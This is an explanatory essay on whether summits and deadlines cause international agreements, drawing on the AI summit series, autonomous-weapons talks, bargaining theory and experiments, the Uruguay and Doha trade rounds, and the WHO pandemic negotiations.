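# Do Summits and Deadlines Produce International AI Agreements?

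## What summits are and how to tell whether they cause agreements

A summit is a scheduled, public meeting of national leaders or ministers, sometimes joined by company executives, that everyone expects to end in an announcement. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made many of their joint promises about artificial intelligence at summits. It isn't obvious how much the summits contributed to these promises beyond providing a place to announce them. Officials usually write the text beforehand, and a government may agree to attend only after seeing a text it could accept.

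In February 2026, 86 countries endorsed a declaration on AI at a summit in New Delhi (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). In November 2026, 128 states at a conference in Geneva could not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can kill without a human giving the final order (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

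These two meetings don't show that summits work and treaty conferences don't. The New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments, so governments gave up almost nothing by endorsing it. The meetings also counted support differently. In New Delhi, each government decided for itself whether to endorse the declaration, and a refusal did not stop the others, just as the previous year's declaration in Paris had gone ahead without the United States. In Geneva, the states worked under a consensus rule, which meant that any participating state could block a decision by objecting. A text with 86 willing supporters would count as a success in New Delhi but could still fail in Geneva.

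### How a summit runs

A summit's host government picks the date and place, decides whom to invite, and has the largest say over the agenda. This matters a good deal for the AI summit series (Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026) because no permanent organisation runs it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes informal governance, host-driven agendas, and a secretariat that each host improvises. Prominent topics in New Delhi included translation between languages, job losses and the electricity that data centres use.

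(Some meetings have no host in this sense. The Geneva conference belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members review it about every five years, whether or not they have anything ready to sign. That difference turns out to be useful later on.)

Each leader appoints an official to negotiate in the weeks or months before the summit. Diplomats call them sherpas, after the guides who help climbers up mountains. Sherpas exchange drafts, consult their ministries at home, and try to leave the leaders as little as possible to argue about. By 10 February 2026, nine days before the leaders were due to gather in New Delhi, a nearly complete text was circulating in European capitals, with blanks for the number and names of the endorsing countries (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026).

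When a delegation objects to a word, the drafters normally leave it on the page and put square brackets around it, often with a rival wording alongside. Anyone who can see the draft can therefore see what remains open. Two days before the Geneva conference ended, for instance, "consider and formulate" stood in the text as an alternative to "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. (Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements about who was to blame need more caution than his account of the wording.)

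Negotiators can remove a bracket by having one side give in, by deleting the passage, or by finding a word that each side can read in its own way. All three produce a clean text and look the same from the outside, but only the first means that a side has changed its position. The Geneva conference ended with an ambiguous word. Its president said that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

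Any text still in brackets goes to the final session, where ministers or ambassadors try to settle it before the meeting closes, often working through the night. Bargaining theory deals with whether a closing date makes negotiators concede or only affects when they make concessions they had already planned.

The announcement can take several forms. Sometimes all the parties publish one text with a list of names under it, and that list can grow after the summit. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations on 21 February, and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. Sometimes each side publishes its own statement instead of a shared text, as the US and China did after President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026, according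 to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The last stage is the follow-up, which gets much less press. The Washington statements provided for an incident channel (an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident), a separate dialogue on AI in November, and further meetings between the two leaders. If a summit changes what anybody does, the change mostly happens during the follow-up, months after the meeting.

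### Declarations, voluntary commitments and treaties

News reports call nearly every document from a summit an agreement and say that countries "signed" it, even though these documents vary widely in kind.

A declaration is a joint political statement that creates no legal duty. In the New Delhi declaration, the participants typically recognise the importance of something or take note of a voluntary initiative.

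A voluntary commitment is a specific public promise, by a state or a company, that no court can enforce. The best-known AI example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in connection with the 2024 Seoul summit. Among other things, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models.

A treaty binds the states that join it under international law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the European Union, opened one such treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. A state that signs a treaty normally has to ratify it, usually through its parliament, before the treaty binds it.

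Treaties have the most legal force of these, but ranking them by legal force is an unreliable guide to everything else. A treaty can restate what its members' laws already require. A voluntary promise to publish a particular document by a particular day may require more. Outsiders can also check whether the document appeared, whereas nobody can check whether a government has recognised the importance of security in AI systems.

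Some outcomes fit none of the three. The Geneva conference produced a mandate for more talks. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Trump and Xi had held three summits in 2026 by late November, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026); the two most recent are in the table below. Governments have announced hosts for the AI summit series through 2028, and Switzerland is next, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

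| Date | Event | Place | Participants | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI summit | Bletchley Park, UK | Governments, AI companies | Declaration |
| May 2024 | AI summit | Seoul | Governments, AI companies | Declaration; voluntary commitments by companies |
| February 2025 | AI summit | Paris | Governments, AI companies | Declaration |
| February 2026 | AI summit | New Delhi | Governments, AI companies | Declaration |
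| July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Geneva | UN member states and others | Discussion |
| September 2026 | US–China leaders' meeting | Washington | Trump, Xi | Separate national statements |
| November 2026 | US–China leaders' meeting | Shenzhen | Trump, Xi | Separate national accounts |
| November 2026 | Review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Geneva | States parties (128 in all) | Mandate for further talks |
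| June 2027 | AI summit | Geneva | Still to come | Still to come |

### Five questions to ask of each case

People who disagree about whether a summit succeeded are often answering different questions. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports two verdicts on the Geneva weapons conference. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward", while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. Both were right, because the ministry was pointing out that there was an agreement and the campaigners were pointing out how little was in it. It helps to take the questions one at a time.

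1. Was there an agreement? This sounds too easy to ask, but sometimes it is hard to answer. After the Shenzhen meeting the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency reported something looser. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations on* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and there is no mention of an agreement on military decisions. The two accounts are compatible. They are also what one would expect to see if the leaders had agreed on a sentiment and on no particular words.

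2. How much did it demand beyond what the parties already planned to do? The right comparison is with their plans, and not with the previous text. Suppose a company intends to publish a safety framework in the spring and then promises at a summit to publish one by the summer. It has made a specific, dated, checkable promise that asks nothing of it.

3. Did the parties that matter join? Who matters depends on the subject. Nearly 100 countries in Geneva spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, but the United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant, and a ban that leaves out the states that build the weapons restrains few of them. For the most capable AI models the necessary parties are the United States, China and a handful of companies. That the US and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration therefore says more about its reach than the total of 86 does. This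 question pulls against the previous one, since the easiest way to get a reluctant power to join is to ask less of it.

4. Did they comply? A signature is an event on one day, and compliance is conduct over years. A high rate of compliance also means little by itself. Parties comply effortlessly with promises to do what they were going to do anyway, and nobody can break a promise that is vague enough. So a good compliance record only counts for something where the agreement demanded something.

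5. Would it have come without the event? There are more answers than yes and no. Without the summit the parties might have made the same promise in the same month, or the same promise two years later, or a weaker one, or none. A summit that brings a useful promise forward by two years has done something, particularly in a field that moves as fast as AI, though less than its host will probably claim.

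The first four questions can mostly be answered by reading documents and waiting, but the last depends on what would have happened without the event, which nobody can observe.

### The selection problem

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) credit the AI summits with the Bletchley Declaration, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and an international scientific report on AI safety. They attribute these results to the series' format, its regular schedule and its ability to secure commitments. This causal claim may well be true, but a list of outputs can't establish it, because governments may call summits and sign texts where agreement was coming anyway (the selection problem).

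Comparing agreement rates with and without summits can mislead badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose governments are negotiating over twenty separate AI issues. Ten are nearly settled and will be finished within the year with or without a summit. On the other ten, governments are too far apart for any meeting to help. Hosts want their summits to succeed, so they choose eight of the nearly settled issues, but they also misjudge and choose two of the hopeless ones. By December, eight of the ten issues with a summit have ended in agreement, compared with two of the ten without one. An observer would naturally conclude from these rates of 80% and 20% that summits quadruple the chances of agreement, even though in this example they have no effect.

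The same thing happens when officials draft a text. Those who want many endorsements remove whatever an important government would refuse, so a long list of endorsers partly reflects how much they removed. It also happens with the timing of announcements. A company that finishes a policy in December has a reason to hold it until a February summit, where it will get more attention. If it does, the summit appears to have produced a policy whose release it delayed.

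The bias can also run the other way. Leaders sometimes meet precisely because their officials are stuck. If summits attract the hardest disputes, a poor record could hide a real effect, just as hospitals have high death rates because sick people go to them. The raw count could therefore overstate or understate the effect of summits, and the selection problem alone is no reason to assume that they have none.

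Some evidence partly avoids this problem. Some dates are set without regard to whether a deal is near, such as the expiry of a law or the regular review of a treaty. The Geneva conference would have met around 2026 however far apart its members were, so it is a fairer test than a summit whose host can shape the agenda around what will succeed, though it is only one case. Successive drafts also provide evidence. If a government refused a phrase for a year and accepted it on the last night, with nothing else having changed, the event probably contributed. If the wording was already in the draft that officials circulated beforehand, the leaders' presence did not produce it, although the prospect of their coming may have hurried the officials along. The late endorsements of the New Delhi declaration are a small piece of similar evidence. Three governments added their names after the summit ended,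 so at least for them the closing day was not what made joining possible.

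## What a deadline does to a negotiation

The three governments that joined the New Delhi declaration late lost nothing by it, but missing other deadlines has more serious consequences. A hard deadline is a date after which agreement becomes impossible or much harder, such as the day a law expires. A soft deadline is a target date that the parties can move with little consequence. Either kind can speed up only negotiators who would otherwise have waited, so the first question is why they wait.

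### Why negotiators wait

Suppose two governments both want an agreement but prefer different terms. Each has a reason to refuse today's offer, because the other might give way tomorrow. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both sides and the first to give in leaves the better deal to the other. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of the United States and France each refusing to back down over a trade concession. While they wait, they go without the benefits of a deal, and the risk grows that one of them will break off the talks and look for other trading partners.

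Delay hurts both states, but it also shows them which one can better withstand going without an agreement. A government normally doesn't know how badly the other side needs a deal, and the other side has good reason to understate it. In one version of Fearon's model, each state knows only its own losses from going without an agreement. The state with the smaller losses holds out longer and gets the better terms.

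(Talks also drag on for reasons that have nothing to do with holding out. Fearon mentions the sheer complexity of some issues, scientific disagreement about what a policy would do, and the time that leaders need to build support at home. Setting a date doesn't settle a scientific disagreement.)

A hard deadline changes the consequence of refusing an offer. Early in the talks, a government that refuses can keep negotiating. If it refuses on the last day, it gets the no-deal outcome, which is whatever a party is left with if the talks end without agreement. A government that was only bluffing has to stop by then, but it has little reason to stop earlier, since the other side might concede first.

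### Why agreements bunch at the deadline

In experiments by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), pairs of people bargained anonymously through computers over how to divide lottery tickets, and a pair that ran out of time got nothing. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds, a pattern the researchers called the deadline effect. When they changed the bargaining conditions, the terms of the agreements changed much more than their timing did.

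Many lawsuits also settle shortly before trial. In one sample of court cases, Williams (1983) found that 70% settled in the last 30 days before the trial, and 13% on the day of the trial.

It's a little puzzling that sensible people wait until the deadline. If both sides can foresee roughly where they will end up on the last day, they could agree on it now. *Optimism, deadline effect, and stochastic deadlines* suggests that they don't because both are too optimistic about their own bargaining power. Each expects to do well in the closing moments, so neither wants to settle early for what the other thinks is fair. The paper also shows mathematically that the deadline effect disappears if the talks end at a random time and the parties can make offers in very quick succession, because there is no known last moment to wait for.

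Private information can produce the same bunching even when neither side is optimistic. In the model of Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2013), one side makes a series of offers without knowing how much the other values a deal. Some deals happen gradually before the deadline, and then a burst happens at the deadline. When failing to agree has worse consequences, more deals happen in total, and a larger share of them happen at the deadline.

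None of this shows that deadlines produce agreements that wouldn't otherwise have happened. A pair that settled with three seconds left might have settled in the fourth minute if nobody had told them about the deadline. Similarly, the fact that negotiators reached a deal at 4 a.m. on the final night is weak evidence that the deadline caused it. Testing whether deadlines cause agreements requires giving some negotiators less time than others.

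### Whether time pressure produces more agreements

Researchers have run many such experiments, and the results conflict. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found that high time pressure made negotiators concede and cooperate more than low time pressure, and made agreement more likely. However, the effect on negotiators' strategy was stronger in simple negotiations than in complex ones, and all the effects were weaker against an inflexible opponent who bargained hard. International negotiations tend to be complex, and the states that matter most are often inflexible.

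Economists got the opposite result in an experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey in 2014 and 2015. They paired 360 students anonymously, and each pair played two department heads dividing a salary budget. A general knowledge quiz decided which of the two was the higher performer. The instructions mentioned that in the past the higher performer had received twice as much as the lower one. So each pair could reasonably call either of two splits fair, two-thirds to one-third because of the precedent, or half each. A pair that didn't agree in time earned nothing from the bargaining.

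When pairs of students had ten minutes to bargain, 4.5% failed to agree. The failure rate rose to 31.4% with 90 seconds and 38.1% with 45 seconds. Slow typing alone doesn't explain the failures, since even the most hurried pairs exchanged several offers. Time pressure mattered more for pairs whose opening proposals were far apart, who could usually close the gap when they had ten minutes. Pairs that did agree reached similar terms whatever the time limit, except that hurried pairs were less likely to split the money equally.

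More time doesn't always help either. In another laboratory experiment, pairs had a fixed number of attempts to agree on how to share a sum of money. Pairs with more attempts failed more often, because they conceded less.

These findings fit together reasonably well if a nearer deadline makes each offer more serious but leaves less time to discover what the other side will accept. The pressure would mostly help negotiators who start close together, while the lost time would hurt those who start far apart, with rival ideas of what is fair. This mechanism is a guess, and the percentages from students with 90 seconds should not be applied to diplomats with six months. Deadlines may also affect diplomats less because they have more experience negotiating. Sutter, Kocher and Strauss (2003) studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and both get nothing if the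 other rejects it. Players rejected about 60% of offers under time pressure, against 20% without it, but the difference vanished when they played repeatedly.

Researchers agree more closely that negotiators gain by revealing a final deadline, although negotiators tend to see a deadline as a weakness they should hide. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* describes an experiment that varied the time pressure, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's alternatives to a deal were. Revealing final deadlines helped negotiators whether their alternatives were strong or weak. Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, attributes the urge to hide deadlines to short-sighted prediction. If one negotiator has to leave at five o'clock, the talks end at five for both of them. A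 counterpart who doesn't know this will concede slowly, and both will leave without a deal.

Secrecy isn't much of an issue at a summit, where everyone knows the date. But the reasoning depends on the deadline being final for both sides. *Tik tok tactics*, a summary of research on time pressure from the business school Esade, distinguishes final deadlines from time costs. Missing a final deadline hurts every party, while time costs can easily fall more heavily on one. In a strike, for example, the company may lose money every day while the union has a large strike fund.

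A summit date may work more like a time cost than a final deadline, because failing to agree by then hurts some governments more than others. If the leaders go home without a text, the host government is embarrassed, while a government that was never keen on the text loses little. The date then puts pressure mostly on the host, which can relieve it by weakening the text.

### A rule for the last offer

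Late in a negotiation, a party has an offer in front of it and must choose between accepting and holding out. Accepting is the better choice if

a ≥ r·b + (1 − r)·[q·d + (1 − q)·e]

Here a is the value of the offer. If the party refuses, the other side yields at the last moment with probability r, which gives the party a deal worth b. If the other side doesn't yield, the deadline holds with probability q, and the party gets the no-deal outcome, worth d. Otherwise the parties extend the talks, and the party gets a later deal worth e. The right-hand side is therefore the average value of holding out, and the rule is to accept the offer if it is worth at least that much.

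Some invented numbers show how much depends on q. Let the offer be worth 4, a last-minute surrender by the other side 7, no deal 0 and a later deal 5, and let the chance of surrender be 0.3. Holding out is then worth 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 from the possible surrender, plus 0.7 × 5 × (1 − q) from the possible extension. The party should accept if

4 ≥ 2.1 + 3.5·(1 − q)

which means that q has to be at least about 0.46. A negotiator who thinks that the deadline has a 90% chance of holding values a refusal at 2.45 and takes the offer. One who thinks that it has a 20% chance values a refusal at 4.9 and turns the same offer down.

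It is the negotiator's belief about the deadline that goes into this calculation. Organisers like to announce that a date is final. The announcement achieves something only if the people in the room believe it, and they will remember how the last final date went. (The next section looks at real deadlines that held and slipped.)

The optimism that makes parties wait until the last moment can, if it is strong enough, prevent a deal even when the deadline is firm. If the party in the example puts the chance of the other side's surrender at 0.5 instead of 0.3, it should accept the offer only if the deadline has at least an 80% chance of holding. Above 4/7, or about 57%, holding out is better than accepting even if the deadline is certain to hold. If both sides are that confident, both hold out, neither surrenders, and a firm deadline leaves them with nothing.

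Sometimes no deadline can help, because the range of possible agreement, the set of terms that every needed party prefers to its no-deal outcome, is empty. A deadline then affects only when the talks fail. Suppose that going without a deal is worth 6 to a government whose agreement is needed, and the best deal anyone could offer it is worth 5. It will reject the current offer, a last-minute concession and any later deal after an extension, because all of them are worth less than 6. This is true whatever the values of b, e and q.

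A deadline can lead a government to accept a deal it would otherwise refuse if something happens on that date that makes the no-deal outcome worse. For example, a government whose no-deal outcome is worth 6 would refuse a deal worth 5, but the deal becomes attractive if a law the government relies on expires that day and cuts its no-deal outcome to 3. Most summit dates bring no such change. The day after a failed AI summit, every government and company has the same options it had the day before.

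### Why lasting agreements are harder to conclude

Many international relations scholars think states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats today can expect retaliation later. Fearon's main argument is that a long future also makes it worth bargaining hard over the terms.

His model has two phases. In the bargaining phase, two states hold out over which of two deals to adopt. In the enforcement phase, they live under the deal, and each could gain by cheating until the other notices and stops cooperating. On a scale from 0 to 1, the deal the first state prefers is worth x a year to it, and the other deal is worth y. The second state gets 1 − x or 1 − y. Each year without a deal, the two states lose c₁ and c₂ respectively. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less a leader cares about a benefit for each year it is delayed.

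What a state hopes to win by holding out is the difference between the two deals, x − y, every year from then on. In today's terms that is worth (x − y)/ρ. At a discount rate of 10%, an extra benefit of 1 a year is worth 10 today, and at 5% it is worth 20. The cost of waiting another week doesn't grow in the same way. The state goes without a week's worth of the deal it likes less, and bears a week's cost of having no deal. So as leaders care more about the future, the prize gets bigger and the price of trying for it stays about the same. Balancing the two gives the average delay, in cases where neither state gives way at the start:

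average delay = (x − y) / (ρ·[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's own illustration, each state values its preferred deal 20% more than the other deal, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. The average delay is then one year, and the states have about a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. These figures are for the slowest outcome the model allows. In other outcomes, one side may give way at once. With a discount rate of 5%, the same formula gives an average delay of two years and about a 39% chance of agreement within a year.

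The same logic applies to how long the agreement will matter. On average, states reach an agreement faster when they have less time to benefit from it. Central bankers who intervene together to steady a currency expect to finish fairly soon, so they gain little from arguing over terms for months. An arms control treaty or an international institution may bind its members for the foreseeable future, which gives them more reason to argue.

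For AI, this suggests that governments should find it easier to agree on something short-lived, such as a joint test of this year's models, than on the powers of a permanent agency. Limiting an agreement to a few years and then renegotiating it would lower the stakes, but it would also weaken one deterrent to cheating, since a state with less future cooperation to lose has less to fear from retaliation. It also matters how much more each side would gain from its preferred deal than from its rival's. Two governments setting up an incident channel can disagree about its details, but neither seems likely to gain much from its preferred version, so they have little reason to hold out. They would have more reason to hold out over limits on how capable a country's models may be.

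Fearon doesn't claim that a long future always causes a standoff. His states can choose between only two deals, whereas real ones can usually split the difference. In the models he considers that allow a continuous series of offers, states typically agree at once if each knows exactly what the other wants. If they don't know, long delays can still occur, because a state that could do without a deal holds out to prove it. The argument gives a reason to expect trouble over lasting agreements, but the formula isn't a forecast.

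The enforcement phase matters for deadlines too. Fearon points out that states have no reason to bargain seriously if neither can tell whether the other is keeping the deal, or if each could gain so much by cheating that no threat would stop it. A state can concede the better terms whenever it likes, because it doesn't intend to observe them. In such cases, he expects to see discussions about how to make monitoring possible, commitments to vague agreements for political purposes, or no bargaining at all.

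This means that a deadline can be very effective at getting governments to sign terms that nobody expects to keep. Expectations about enforcement also complicate the selection problem. Fearon quotes Putnam and Bayne's study of the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, which found "little evidence that the negotiations were hampered by mutual fear of reneging". But governments that expect a deal to fall apart tend not to negotiate it in earnest, so the serious negotiations that scholars study are mostly the ones where enforcement looked manageable. The finding therefore doesn't show that enforcement seldom gets in the way of agreement. Looking only at the AI agreements that summits did produce creates the same problem.

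### The case against deadlines

Critics of deadlines worry that negotiators meet them by deleting disputed points or making them ambiguous. On the last night, a delegate who wants to give way on a substantive point may need permission from a capital where it is three in the morning. Deleting the point or finding an ambiguous word, like "elaborate" in Geneva, takes a few minutes and is the fastest way to finish the text. If an issue is dropped this way, nobody will list it among the summit's results, and the agreement will still be counted.

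The experiments provide little evidence of how serious this is, because they mostly measure whether people agreed and on what division. In the Bilkent experiment, the students bargained over a single number, so their agreements couldn't be vague, and the experimenters paid out whatever each pair had agreed, so nobody could sign and then fail to comply. A real deadline could raise the number of agreements and lower the share that last, but experiments of this kind would detect only the increase in agreements.

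A deadline can also encourage brinkmanship. Negotiators who know that the real bargaining will happen at the end have a reason to save their concessions until then, and to let the talks come close to failing so that the other side panics. Usually one side gives way, but sometimes both wait too long and lose a deal they both wanted.

Supporters of deadlines usually reply that talks without one can drift for years, because officials have other work and ministries often postpone decisions when they can. The experiment in which pairs with more attempts conceded less is some evidence for this, although its negotiations lasted minutes rather than years. A vague text can also be useful. Fearon notes that states sometimes sign a framework agreement to give structure to further discussions. A poor text that schedules another meeting may be worth more than a good draft that nobody has finished.

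The reply answers the charge of brinkmanship better than the charge of vagueness. A deadline has probably worked if it produces a specific agreement, even after a last-minute scare. If it produces wording that lets every party continue as before, the talks have still drifted, and the ceremony makes it look as if they haven't. Vague text is useful only if later meetings produce something firmer, and the question of whether deadlines work then applies to the next deadline.

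### When a deadline should work

Putting the experiments and the models together, a deadline has a fair chance of causing an agreement under these conditions:

- **Every party whose consent is needed prefers some available deal to no deal.** Under a consensus rule this means every participating state, and each extra state can only shrink the range of possible agreement.
- **The parties believe that the date will hold.** It helps if someone outside the talks set it, or if an extension needs the consent of a party that would be happy to see the talks end. A summit date is odd in this respect. The meeting itself will almost certainly take place on the day, but nothing stops officials from carrying on afterwards, so negotiators may treat it as a soft deadline for the agreement.
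- **Missing the date hurts the parties that are holding out.** If it hurts only the host, the host will make the concessions.
- **Each side has a realistic idea of what the other will accept.** Otherwise both may wait for a surrender that isn't coming. Months of exchanging bracketed drafts probably help more here than anything that happens on the last night.
- **There is time for the work that has to come first.** A date can cut short a standoff, but it can't produce a missing measurement technique or a majority in somebody's parliament.
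- **The subject resists vague wording.** A promise to publish a named document by a named day is hard to blur. With a promise to promote responsible innovation, the negotiators can meet any deadline at all.

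## Deadlines fixed by law and deadlines that can be extended: trade and pandemic talks

Negotiators usually set their own deadlines, so they can move them. The Uruguay Round of trade talks is the best-known exception. An American law that the negotiators could not change set the final deadline of 15 December 1993, and the talks ended that day, after seven years and several missed deadlines. In the next round, negotiators faced the same kind of legal deadline and missed it. Health negotiators have spent the five years since December 2021 working on a pandemic agreement under deadlines that they can extend, and they have done so repeatedly.

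### How an American law set the date for 116 countries

The Uruguay Round began in Punta del Este in September 1986 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that had governed most world trade since 1948. A trade round covers many subjects at once, so a country that gives ground on one can gain on another. Ministers planned to finish in Brussels in December 1990, but they couldn't agree on how to reform farm trade and extended the talks.

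Missing that date may well have improved the result. A deal in Brussels in December 1990 would probably have been narrower, since governments had only just started to discuss a permanent trade organisation. Three years later they agreed to create one, the World Trade Organization (WTO).

The later date came from the way the United States approves trade deals. Congress has power over foreign trade, so it can rewrite a deal after the president has negotiated it. Other governments don't like making their best offers if they may have to bargain again. Under fast-track authority, Congress promises in advance to vote yes or no on the whole deal, but the promise expires.

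The US Congress's *Public Law 103-49* (1993) gave President Clinton until 15 April 1994 to enter into an agreement and required him to notify Congress at least 120 days earlier, by 15 December 1993. Legally, the notice only had to announce his intention to enter into the agreement. But *US FAST TRACK DEADLINE* (Raghavan, 1993) quotes an anonymous Washington trade expert who expected Congress to demand most of the 120 days to read the final text, because earlier presidents had abused the procedure.

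The date was less fixed than this suggests. The same law replaced earlier limits of June 1991 and May 1993. According to *NEGOTIATIONS TO AWAIT NEW U.S. FAST TRACK AUTHORITY?* (Raghavan, 1993), most of the key countries had privately stopped believing in October 1992 that an earlier notification date, 1 March 1993, would hold. Congress could also have granted another extension in December. Clinton told the other governments that the deadline was "firm", but presidents would say this even if an extension were possible.

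Two things had changed since the 1990 Brussels meeting. In November 1992, the United States and the European Community (the forerunner of the European Union) reached a deal on agriculture, which removed the dispute that had caused that meeting to fail. And Clinton himself had asked Congress for this date in April 1993 (Los Angeles Times, 1993). Negotiators may have believed that, having just used one extension, he would find it awkward to ask for another, though this is a guess. In terms of the acceptance rule in the previous section, the deadline had become more likely to hold just as an acceptable deal was becoming possible.

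### What the last days settled and what they dropped

In the final week, the Americans and Europeans negotiated with each other while everyone else waited. Their main dispute was over European restrictions on American films and television programmes. *SHIFTING TARGETS FOR A FINAL DEADLINE?* (Raghavan, 1993) describes how delegates from other countries stood by through the night on Monday 13 December, unable to meet. The final deadline held, but the interim ones slipped. Officials had wanted delegations to approve the remaining texts by Sunday night, but they put that off by 24 hours and then gave countries until noon on the 15th to hand in their lists of market-opening commitments.

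The US and the Community announced on the 14th that they had resolved their differences. In several cases they had done so by taking the subject out:

- **Films and television.** They agreed to disagree. Clinton had insisted that any accord must cover audiovisual services, and this one didn't.
- **Aircraft subsidies.** They left an existing bilateral arrangement in place and went on talking.
- **Steel.** Negotiations on a separate agreement continued.
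- **Financial services.** The US wanted to reserve its fullest market opening for countries of its choice. It agreed to suspend that reservation for six months after the agreement took effect, after which every country could think again.

Even so, the remaining package was large, and its specific commitments required governments to change their policies. *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Clinton, 1993), sent on the day of the deadline, notified Congress of agreements to reduce farm export subsidies, bring textiles under ordinary trade rules, protect intellectual property, open trade in services and strengthen the procedure for settling disputes.

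Some work also remained unfinished. The detailed country-by-country commitments weren't available until the signing in Marrakesh in April 1994, according to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. Negotiators used the four months that the law required between notice and signature to complete the remaining work.

The deadline put more pressure on some countries than on others. With about a day left, the US and the Community were still pressing India and Pakistan to open their textile markets in return for ending quotas that had held back those countries' exports for over 30 years. Indian and Pakistani officials objected that they were being asked to make concessions twice for the same benefit. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2003) describes how powerful states in the GATT and WTO could use leverage from outside the rules to obtain a consensus that favoured them. In this case the treaty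 itself added to that leverage, because the US and others planned to leave the old GATT and join its replacement, so a country that refused the package couldn't simply keep the market access it already had.

The subjects that negotiators left out had mixed outcomes. WTO members concluded a financial services agreement in 1997. The aircraft dispute led to litigation between the US and the EU that began in 2004 and lasted until a truce in 2021. Postponing an issue sometimes gives governments time to solve it, but the 1993 deadline only removed aircraft from the talks and did not help resolve the dispute.

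The law almost certainly caused the agreement to arrive on that day. Without it, the Americans and Europeans probably would not have set aside their dispute over films that week, since neither had changed its mind. But the earlier fast-track limits had produced no agreement while the farm dispute was open, which suggests that the deadline helped settle only the small differences that remained after other bargaining.

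### Why the next legal deadline failed

WTO members launched the Doha Round in November 2001 and set a deadline of 1 January 2005. They missed it, aimed for the end of 2006, and suspended the talks in July 2006. Meanwhile, the American president had newly granted fast-track authority, now called trade promotion authority, which expired in mid-2007. Everyone knew that date years ahead, but it passed without a deal, and Congress did not renew the authority until 2015.

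A sceptic might say that negotiators had learned from the Uruguay Round to expect extensions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same expiry worked elsewhere. American and South Korean negotiators finished a bilateral trade agreement at the start of April 2007, just in time to give Congress 90 days' notice, and signed it on 30 June. They had the same Congress and the same law. (The signature didn't settle matters even there. The two governments reopened the terms on cars in 2010, and the agreement took effect only in 2012.)

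Refusing a deal was less risky in 2007 than in 1993, when a country that refused the package risked losing its place in the trading system. In 2007 it kept everything it had won in 1993, including the dispute procedure. When fast-track authority expired, countries lost only the chance of new American concessions. India and Brazil thought the US offer on farm subsidies was too small to be worth much, and even a firm deadline puts little pressure on countries that don't greatly want what they would lose by missing it.

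More governments also had to agree. In 1993 a deal between the US and the EU had removed most of the obstacles to a deal among 116 countries. By the late 2000s the WTO had about 150 members, and the US and the EU could no longer settle the main terms between themselves and present them to India, Brazil and China.

Ministers tried again in July 2008, a year after the authority had lapsed, in nine days of talks in Geneva. Pascal Lamy, then head of the WTO, said that positions had converged on 18 of the 20 topics on his list. The talks broke down over the nineteenth, how large a surge in imports should allow developing countries to raise tariffs to protect their farmers. Members had to accept the package as a whole and by consensus, so the convergence on 18 topics produced no agreement. Goldstein and Sykes blame these two requirements, along with the WTO's appeals body, for a rigidity that eroded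 American support for the organisation. Members later separated customs procedures from the package and reached an agreement on them in 2013.

So negotiators in 2008 couldn't set aside the issue of protection for India's farmers, as the US and the Community had set aside films in 1993. A trade deal without films was still worth having for both of them, but India regarded protection for its farmers as central to whether it could accept the rest.

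### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

In December 2021 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate an agreement on preventing and responding to pandemics. They aimed to finish by the May 2024 meeting of the World Health Assembly, which is held every year. The draft of 24 May used green highlighting for text with initial agreement, yellow for text on which positions were converging, and brackets for disputed words. But the negotiators worked on the principle that ["nothing is agreed until everything is agreed"](WHO), so even the green passages were only provisional.

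At the same Assembly, governments faced the same closing date for two texts but finished only one, which shows how much depended on the subject. On the last day, 1 June 2024, the member states amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks, but gave themselves up to another year for the pandemic agreement, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly agreement reached on wide-ranging, decisive package of amendments* (2024).

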